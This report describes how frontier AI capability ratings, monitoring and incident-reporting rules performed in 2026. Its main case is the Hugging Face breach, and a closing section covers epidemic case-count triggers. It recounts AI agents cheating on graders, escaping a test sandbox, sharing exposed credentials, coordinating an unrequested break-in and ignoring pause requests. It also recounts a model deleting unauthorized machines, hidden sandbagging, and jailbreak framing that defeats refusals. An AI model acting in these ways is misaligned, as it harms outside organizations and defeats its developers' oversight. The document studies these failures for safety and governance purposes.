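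In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a skilled person at least eight hours and only five would take at least 16. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. A model that solved all five of the longest tasks might still be able to solve as few as 55% of similar tasks. METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs don't increase the number of tasks sampled.

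The method of analysis also matters more when the tasks are too easy. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

AISI limits each attempt at its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, the limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do.

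### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

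| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

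If a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, Sol would have been below it by METR's usual method and above it by the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the model's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR could not establish it with the test designed to measure this ability.

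METR has since extended its tests, and in November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, so this test is still too hard for the models. But people take longer to score such work than a computer does, so testers can probably run fewer attempts, and a few failures are only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

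## The Hugging Face breach and the rating that preceded it

In July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had recently rated High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

### Why OpenAI rated Sol High

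OpenAI gives its reasons in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which is dated July 9 but includes a correction from June 27. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets". For complete attacks, the two definitions therefore differ mainly in the word "reasonably" and the requirement that the strategy be new.

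To rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI had Sol look for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol had a large computing budget and could pursue many lines of investigation at once, sometimes for days. It found promising flaws and gained partial control of some programs, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was Sol's judgment about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. It counted the result as evidence against a Critical rating, but warned that all its scores were lower bounds and that longer runs or "novel interactions" might reveal greater capability.

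Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on real software and hardware. Sol found previously unknown flaws in a common database system and in current mobile phones, although the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones. Irregular judged Sol unreliable at carrying out many kinds of attack from start to finish. Sol finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small networks with weak security if given access and told to attack.

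### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of nearly 900 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model with tools, and meant them to work independently of one another.

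During May and June, agents in other runs had found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages through an internal service for installing software. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again by July 8. On July 10, one of them found and shared Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By July 13, they had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

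Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, that these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on other AI agents to help them, which were often unreliable.

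Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but expected the automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to find solutions online. Either way, the attack was useless to the agents, because OpenAI's version of the scorer accepted any correct flag.

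An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack. Sol played a smaller part: one Sol agent repeated an exploit that the other model's agents had discovered and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but failed to get much further. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data.

### The dispute over the Critical threshold

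Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that several outside experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said a plain reading supported the same conclusion. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. That promise covers models in development whether or not OpenAI plans to release them, so if the experts were right, it would have applied to the research model too.

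Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. A model can qualify as Critical by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. The agents used several unknown flaws, but it is unclear whether any was severe enough. Johnson suggested that the definition might require something like control over the core of an operating system. The agents also used exposed credentials, so the breach is little evidence of whether they could have broken in without them.

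The experts have a better case under the other condition, which concerns new strategies for attacking hardened targets. The agents devised and carried out the attack on Hugging Face without being given a plan. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", so it would find it hard to argue that the target wasn't hardened. It could still argue that the condition describes what one model can do, while this attack took hundreds of agents running two models.

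OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the threshold. In its first disclosure, on July 21, it had promised to take the findings to its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends ratings. But nothing public shows that it raised either model's rating. OpenAI added new results to Sol's system card on August 3 and left the rating at High. On September 1 it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so neither model in the breach had received that rating by then. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Sol's relative for security work, was still rated High in November.

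On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. This was at least as strict as the halt that a Critical rating would have required, although the model had not received that rating.

### Why the rating gave so little warning

Testers may have underestimated Sol. Some agents in ExploitGym could reason for far longer than customers' versions can, and longer reasoning often raises a model's success rate. Sol solved about 10% of Irregular's challenges before its release and 15% in the later comparison with Astra, though the set of challenges had changed. But Sol's small part in the breach is only weak evidence that its rating was too low, because repeating an exploit is much easier than discovering one.

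The research model accounts for more of the gap. In July, OpenAI described it as even more capable than Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the two "comparable in scale", which refers to their size, so their abilities could still differ. Sol's rating could not have measured the research model's abilities. The public can learn little from a product's rating about the other models its developer is running. The research model did its damage during tests meant to measure how dangerous it was.

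The agents also achieved more together than they could have alone. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. A single agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finishing. If 50 agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.05%. If they share every success, so that all of them can move to the next step as soon as one completes the current step, the group's chance is about 97%.

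Real agents don't cooperate that smoothly. OpenAI found that they sometimes got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI had also tested Sol as more than a lone agent, since its test for the Critical level allowed many parallel lines of work. But those lines were part of one organized search, and OpenAI had not planned for hundreds of agents with different tasks recruiting one another. This may be the most important weakness in the rating, because a score for one model can be very weak evidence of what a large group of its agents could do.

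The threshold may also have been too high. A model could break into a company from start to finish and still be rated High if the company were only "reasonably" hardened. But a lower threshold helps only if the developer applies the rules attached to it. A High rating already required protection against a model's own misbehavior in large-scale internal use. In February, OpenAI had argued that this rule didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, because the model hadn't been shown to work on its own for long periods. Johnson pointed out that the models in the breach clearly could work that way, and asked where the safeguards were.

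The missing safeguards help explain why the attack happened in a test. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It designed that experiment after the breach, knowing what to look for, so the protection might be weaker against a different kind of misbehavior. These safeguards also change what a model tries to do without reducing its underlying ability.

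### Ability and inclination

A model's propensity is how likely it is to do something in a given situation. Capability scores leave this out by design. A model that can break into a company but does so only when asked is dangerous mainly when a user wants a break-in, while one that does so unasked is dangerous even when its users mean no harm.

OpenAI had told the models to pursue "advanced exploitation", according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". She thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the models had been directed to do, Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports. She is right that the agents may have had no purpose beyond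 passing the test. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and some joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorized. Others recognized this too and refused, so ability alone did not determine what an agent did.

Sol's system card already contained warnings about propensity. OpenAI reported that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted. In one case, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, shut down the processes running on them and removed working copies of code, possibly losing unsaved work. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without permission. Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's hacking tests. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

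These incidents resemble the breach more closely than any of Sol's hacking scores do, but the cybersecurity rating covers only ability, so they could not change it. More reassuringly, AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, and OpenAI stressed that Sol's unwanted actions were rare. But if 1 agent in 1,000 attacks an outside system, a run of 30,000 agents will still produce about 30 attackers. In July, the agents could also recruit others.

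### Two tests of unrequested attacks

After the breach, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The test placed decoys in a simulated environment, so that a model could target the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to, and that it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

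AISI got the opposite ranking. In its simulations, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Such attacks tamper with software other people rely on. The figures come from TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), which describes tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off.

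| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An attempt to reach off-limits infrastructure | A completed attack on targets outside the task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both results can be right. OpenAI counted attempts, which measure propensity fairly directly, while AISI's figures cover completed attacks, which also depend on skill. AISI would have got similar figures if both models had attempted an attack in 30% of its runs, with Astra almost always succeeding and Sol succeeding about a fifth of the time. Its figures therefore don't show that Astra is more inclined than Sol to attack, although Astra must have attempted an attack in at least the 29.2% of runs where it completed one.

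Astra's zero attempts in the decoy test are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI had modeled the test on the Hugging Face breach and had concentrated on training Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. A model could learn to leave a test's own infrastructure alone and still attack outside software when a different task makes that useful. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of tests, and even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with an attempt rate of up to 3%.

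Awareness of being tested could have pushed the two results in opposite directions. A model that recognizes a decoy has a reason to avoid it, while a model that thinks a whole network is fake may see no harm in attacking it. In AISI's simulations, Astra often raised the possibility that the network was fake. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger in real use. But an agent could also mistake a real company for part of a test and do as much damage as one that meant harm.

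## What monitoring sees after testing

If testing rates a model below a capability threshold that it has crossed, the developer can still discover the error by monitoring the model in use. Someone has to notice the use, recognize it as harmful, trace it to the model, and report it to people who can act. The developer then has to ask whether the incident shows that the rating was too low.

Each of these steps loses some incidents, and the losses compound. Suppose a model has an ability that testers missed, and it causes 100 serious incidents. If each of the five steps succeeds 70% of the time, only about 17 incidents (100 × 0.7⁵) would lead the developer to reconsider the rating. Improving one step to 95% would raise that number only to about 23.

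One successful attack is enough, though, to show that the model can carry it out. If each of the five steps has the same 70% success rate and the steps fail independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one of ten incidents gets through all five. If all ten take place where nobody is monitoring, the developer may miss every one.

### Where incidents are lost

A developer that hosts a model can record how customers use it. But much of the harm happens outside the developer's systems, after a user has copied model-written code to his own computer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company may learn of an incident through its own monitoring or from sources such as regulators, the press and users' complaints.

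Staff can also see an incident without recognizing how serious it is. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using the message board that agents had improvised, and also saw forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, staff linked the scanning to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. Staff who expect a hacking test to produce suspicious activity may not notice when it goes too far. People who monitor customers have a similar problem, because defenders and criminals often ask for the same exploits.

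Tracing the harm to a model can be even harder. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its internal systems but did not at first connect it to the breach.

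The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on July 20. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A criminal who got a model to write an exploit and then ran it from his own computer might leave no such clues.

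Even when an incident is traced to a model, the model's rating may not change. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made its security and monitoring much stricter but kept GPT-5.6 Sol's rating at High.

### How long discovery took

Four incidents that became public in 2026 give some idea of the delays: the Hugging Face breach, an incident involving the online portal of Medicare (Australia's public health insurance program), an incident at Google, and Anthropic's breaches of three organizations. Constantin reports that Anthropic's models gained access to those organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The table gives a range where only the month is available.

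| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | June | August | September | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's three organizations | From April | Probably late July | July 30 | About 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Google | May | Not given | September | Unknown | 3 to 5 months |

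Each delay runs from the start of the event, so Anthropic's later breaches took less time to discover than its first. Anthropic's discovery date is inferred from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, which reports that Anthropic announced its findings after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure. For Hugging Face, the discovery date is the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

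These delays show that a model can break into a real organization months before the public hears of it. Anthropic's case is particularly worrying because the breaches happened in evaluations, where the developer chose the model and the task. Misuse by a customer trying to avoid attention could take longer to find, although developers may monitor their products more closely than their research.

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. OpenAI took 23 days after the June 27 alert to trace the breach. On May 26, agents in an unrelated run had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet. OpenAI described this three months later, in its August 26 technical report, and said it had no evidence of a link to the July attack.

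The table cannot show how long discovery usually takes, because it leaves out undiscovered incidents. Suppose half of all incidents are discovered after one month and the other half after a year. Six months after a group of incidents, only the first half would have been discovered, so the average delay would appear to be one month when the true average is six and a half.

The number of disclosures also depends on how hard companies look. If Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, the cluster of disclosures between July and September may partly reflect more searching rather than more attacks. A company that reports no incidents may have safer models, or it may have searched less.

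A developer could estimate how much its monitoring misses by staging harmless incidents and counting how many its staff catch. OpenAI says it is adding automated tests of its security controls. Such tests would give a detection rate only for the kinds of incident somebody thought to stage, and the Hugging Face breach involved behavior that OpenAI had not planned for.

### What OpenAI now monitors

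OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. The company had concentrated on monitoring employees' use of its most capable models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest.

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not being monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports. If a developer decides how closely to watch a model by how capable it seems, underestimating the model leads to both a low rating and weak monitoring, which is a serious weakness in any plan to use monitoring as a backup for testing.

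OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement has covered every use of tools since August 7. The later technical report sets a broader goal of monitoring all work in which a model is connected to tools. Until OpenAI reaches that goal, the rule depends on a judgment about capability, so a model that OpenAI wrongly judged less capable than Sol could go unmonitored.

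The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. The agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems in July, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage. But the alert target is measured from the moment of detection, so it doesn't cover activity that the system misses or any delay before detection.

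OpenAI believes the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been openly discussing their plans for days, but OpenAI had already studied this case when it made the claim. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and in June the staff received one and let the run continue. The rule that staff must pause unless they can rule out a problem may therefore matter as much as the extra coverage.

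OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the model being monitored, though this varies widely between runs. A large developer can afford the extra compute, but the expense gives it a reason to exempt models it considers harmless, and its tests may have missed abilities in some of those models.

A capable model might also interfere with the monitoring. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents got into the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the cases that OpenAI has described, the models tried to hide what they had done from automated graders, but did not change the logs its monitors read. However, Astra successfully hid its sandbagging when told to, which suggests that developers cannot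 count on later models being as easy to monitor.

### Open-weight models

All of this monitoring depends on the developer running the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, the developer has no account to vet or close and no record of what they ask. The developer also cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have, and users can remove the safeguards it built in.

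GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how little time this can leave. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks because of its hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under the MIT license, which lets people use and alter the model freely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's limits were temporary, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetting.

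Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software on which Astra later scored 100%. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release and makes available only to trusted users, succeeded in 56 of 410 (14%). The two models were about equally good on this test, since a gap of six successes could easily be due to chance.

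GLM-5.3's built-in refusals gave little protection. It refused a direct malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers presented the request as an authorized security exercise. When the researchers altered the model to weaken its refusals, its refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, while its general scientific ability stayed much the same. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the release.

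Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. It also chose the tests and the comparison. But government testers have found similar gaps. Kumari reports that CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, estimated in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier in cybersecurity. AISI, its British counterpart, found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (the version before GLM-5.3), matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

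If the gap stays at about four months, restricting a closed model mainly delays attackers, but the delay can be valuable. According to Anthropic, trusted defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Attackers can't later exploit the flaws that defenders fix during the delay. However, a developer's own records may make its restrictions look more effective than they are. If criminals switch to GLM-5.3 after OpenAI refuses them, OpenAI will see less misuse even if the number of attacks stays the same.

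Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or small software company can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own systems without applying for access or sending its code to anyone, which is particularly useful for organizations that OpenAI or Anthropic would be slow to approve. But this doesn't make misuse of the model any easier to observe. The first sign of an attack will usually come from the victim, who may have no way to find out which model the attacker used.

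### Which incidents developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Act's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. The table summarizes both sets of rules, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

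| Rules | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a "catastrophic risk": over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |
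| SB 53 | Any of the above that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

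The Hugging Face breach probably falls outside most of California's definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, since the agents got around its controls and some tried to mislead the automated scorer. But the law exempts deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test counts as such an evaluation, and whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI at all.

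SB 53 also seems to leave out much of the misuse that access restrictions are meant to prevent. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that carry out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that evade control. On a plain reading, it would not cover a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage if a criminal closely directed the model.

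The European Code is broader, and a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to file its first report by July 25, five days after learning that its models were involved. It is less clear whether the Code covers a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

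The Code does not require a separate incident report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Its rules on incident reports mention near misses only as something to include when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. OpenAI's June 27 alert might have qualified as a near miss at the time. Reporting near misses could warn regulators before anyone is harmed, but companies would have to file many more reports.

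Both sets of deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. A company that discovers an April breach in late July can meet a five-day deadline and still report the breach more than 80 days after it happened. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for outsiders to report problems. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state, but a victim of an attack may not know that an AI model was involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's criticism of the law, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

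The public may not learn much from the reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027. Outside researchers will still have to rely on disclosures by the company or the press to learn how long a particular company took to discover an incident.

The Code requires companies to investigate the causes of a serious incident to inform their risk assessments, which gives them a reason to reconsider a model's rating. SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to say whether the model did something its tests had indicated it could not do.

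## Case-count triggers in epidemics and drug safety

Health authorities close schools, vaccinate whole districts and suspend vaccines when the number of recorded cases gets too high. To write such a rule, an authority has to decide what counts as a case, which population to compare the cases with, and over how many days to count them. It also has to choose the restrictions and the case numbers at which they start and end. Changing any of these can bring action forward or delay it by weeks.

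### Germany's emergency brake

In April 2021, Germany's parliament added a nationwide trigger, which Germans called the federal emergency brake, to the *Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases in Humans* (2021). The trigger was based on the number of new coronavirus infections recorded per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days in each county or city. If a county or city exceeded 100 on three days in a row, restrictions began there two days later.

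A household could then meet only one other person, and most people had to stay indoors between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Restaurants could sell only takeaway food. Non-essential shops could admit customers only by appointment and with a negative test. Above 150, those shops had to stop admitting customers, and above 165, most schools had to stop teaching in person.

The restrictions ended after five working days in a row below 100. They started and ended at the same level, but the longer wait before lifting them made a county hovering around 100 less likely to open and close every few days.

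The population used to calculate the rate can determine whether a rule like this takes effect. In a town of 40,000 people, 41 cases in a week exceed 100 per 100,000, so an outbreak in one factory could close every restaurant. In a county of 400,000, the same 41 cases would be only about 10 per 100,000.

The level of 100 came partly from experience. In a draft, the federal health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) explained that earlier measures starting at 50 had not stopped the rate from doubling to 100. The purpose was to keep the health system working, according to a paper from Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Infections measure that only indirectly, and as Germany vaccinated its older people, the same number of infections sent fewer patients to hospital.

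The brake expired on June 30, 2021. In September, parliament made hospital admissions the main indicator, and in November federal and state leaders agreed on stricter rules at 3, 6 and 9 Covid-19 admissions per 100,000 people in seven days. Reports of admissions often arrived late, so the first figure published for any week was too low and rose as more reports came in.

Recorded infections fell steeply in Germany while the brake was in force. But vaccination was speeding up and summer was coming, so the decline alone does not show how much the brake contributed.

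### Imperial College's on-and-off rule

A year earlier, in the Imperial College London report *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues had simulated a rule based on intensive-care patients. They chose these patients because hospitals were testing the sickest people most thoroughly.

In the main illustration, Great Britain starts social distancing and closes schools and universities when it records more than 100 new intensive-care cases in a week. It lifts these measures when the weekly number falls below 50. People with symptoms and their households stay at home throughout. The distancing and closures switch on and off repeatedly and are in force about two-thirds of the time.

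Ferguson and colleagues also tried other levels. The table gives their results over two years, assuming each infected person initially infects 2.4 others and the measures end at a quarter of the "on" level.

| "On" level (intensive-care cases a week) | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds needed | Share of time under social distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
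| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Waiting for 400 cases instead of 60 before imposing restrictions leads to about four and a half times as many deaths, but cuts the country's time under restrictions by only 7 percentage points, or about seven weeks in two years. The difference is small because the country needs much the same restrictions to stop the epidemic growing at either level, though more people are sick at the higher one.

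The "off" level made less difference. With an "on" level of 100, lifting the measures at 75 cases instead of 25 raised deaths from 13,000 to 16,000. The share of time under restrictions did not change, because lockdowns were shorter but more frequent.

Hospital numbers take two to three weeks to show the effect of new measures, so they keep rising after the trigger is reached. Britain had about 5,000 intensive-care beds for a surge, and Ferguson and colleagues concluded that it had to act before intensive-care admissions passed 200 a week.

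An early trigger can do less good than a late one when the measures last for a fixed time. In simulations of three-month measures, one combination of home isolation, household quarantine and general social distancing cut peak demand for beds by 33% if it began after 100 intensive-care cases, but by 51% if it began after 3,000. The early start left most people without immunity, so the epidemic returned when the measures ended. A low "on" level is therefore much more useful when the rule can switch the measures on again.

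These figures depend on assumptions about a virus that scientists had known about for less than three months and about how far people would comply. Britain went into lockdown a week after the report but never adopted this on-and-off rule, so nobody can compare the simulation with a real result.

### Austin's staged alerts

Austin, Texas, put such a rule into practice. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe how they chose its levels. The system had four stages, from blue, when the city only recommended masks and distancing, to red, when it told people to stay at home. The stage depended on the number of new Covid-19 patients admitted to Austin's hospitals each day, averaged over seven days.

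The researchers assigned a penalty to each day spent in a stage. A day in red counted ten times as much as a day in orange, which counted ten times as much as a day in yellow, and so on. They then simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times and looked for the admission thresholds with the lowest total penalty that would keep patients within the available intensive-care beds in at least 95% of the simulations. The resulting thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. Each stage had to last at least two weeks.

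They compared this rule with four others in a fresh set of 300 simulations, assuming that Austin had 331 intensive-care beds for Covid-19 patients.

| Rule | What starts the red stage | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, designed around all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
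| Based on France's rule | Covid-19 patients in 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Based on Harvard's rule | 25 recorded cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French rule kept the city in lockdown for longer than Austin's and was far more likely to leave patients without a bed. Bed occupancy lags infections because it includes people who caught the virus weeks before, so by the time the red stage began, the epidemic was large and took longer to bring down. Under the Harvard rule, the city never ran out of beds but spent three times as long in the red stage as it did under Austin's rule.

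This comparison favors Austin's rule, because its designers tested it in the same model they had used to choose its levels, while France and Harvard had designed theirs for other purposes. The city's experience that winter is a better test. In October 2020, Austin's hospitals reduced their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated, and the city lowered its levels for orange and red. It waited to announce the change until admissions were rising, because it feared undermining public trust.

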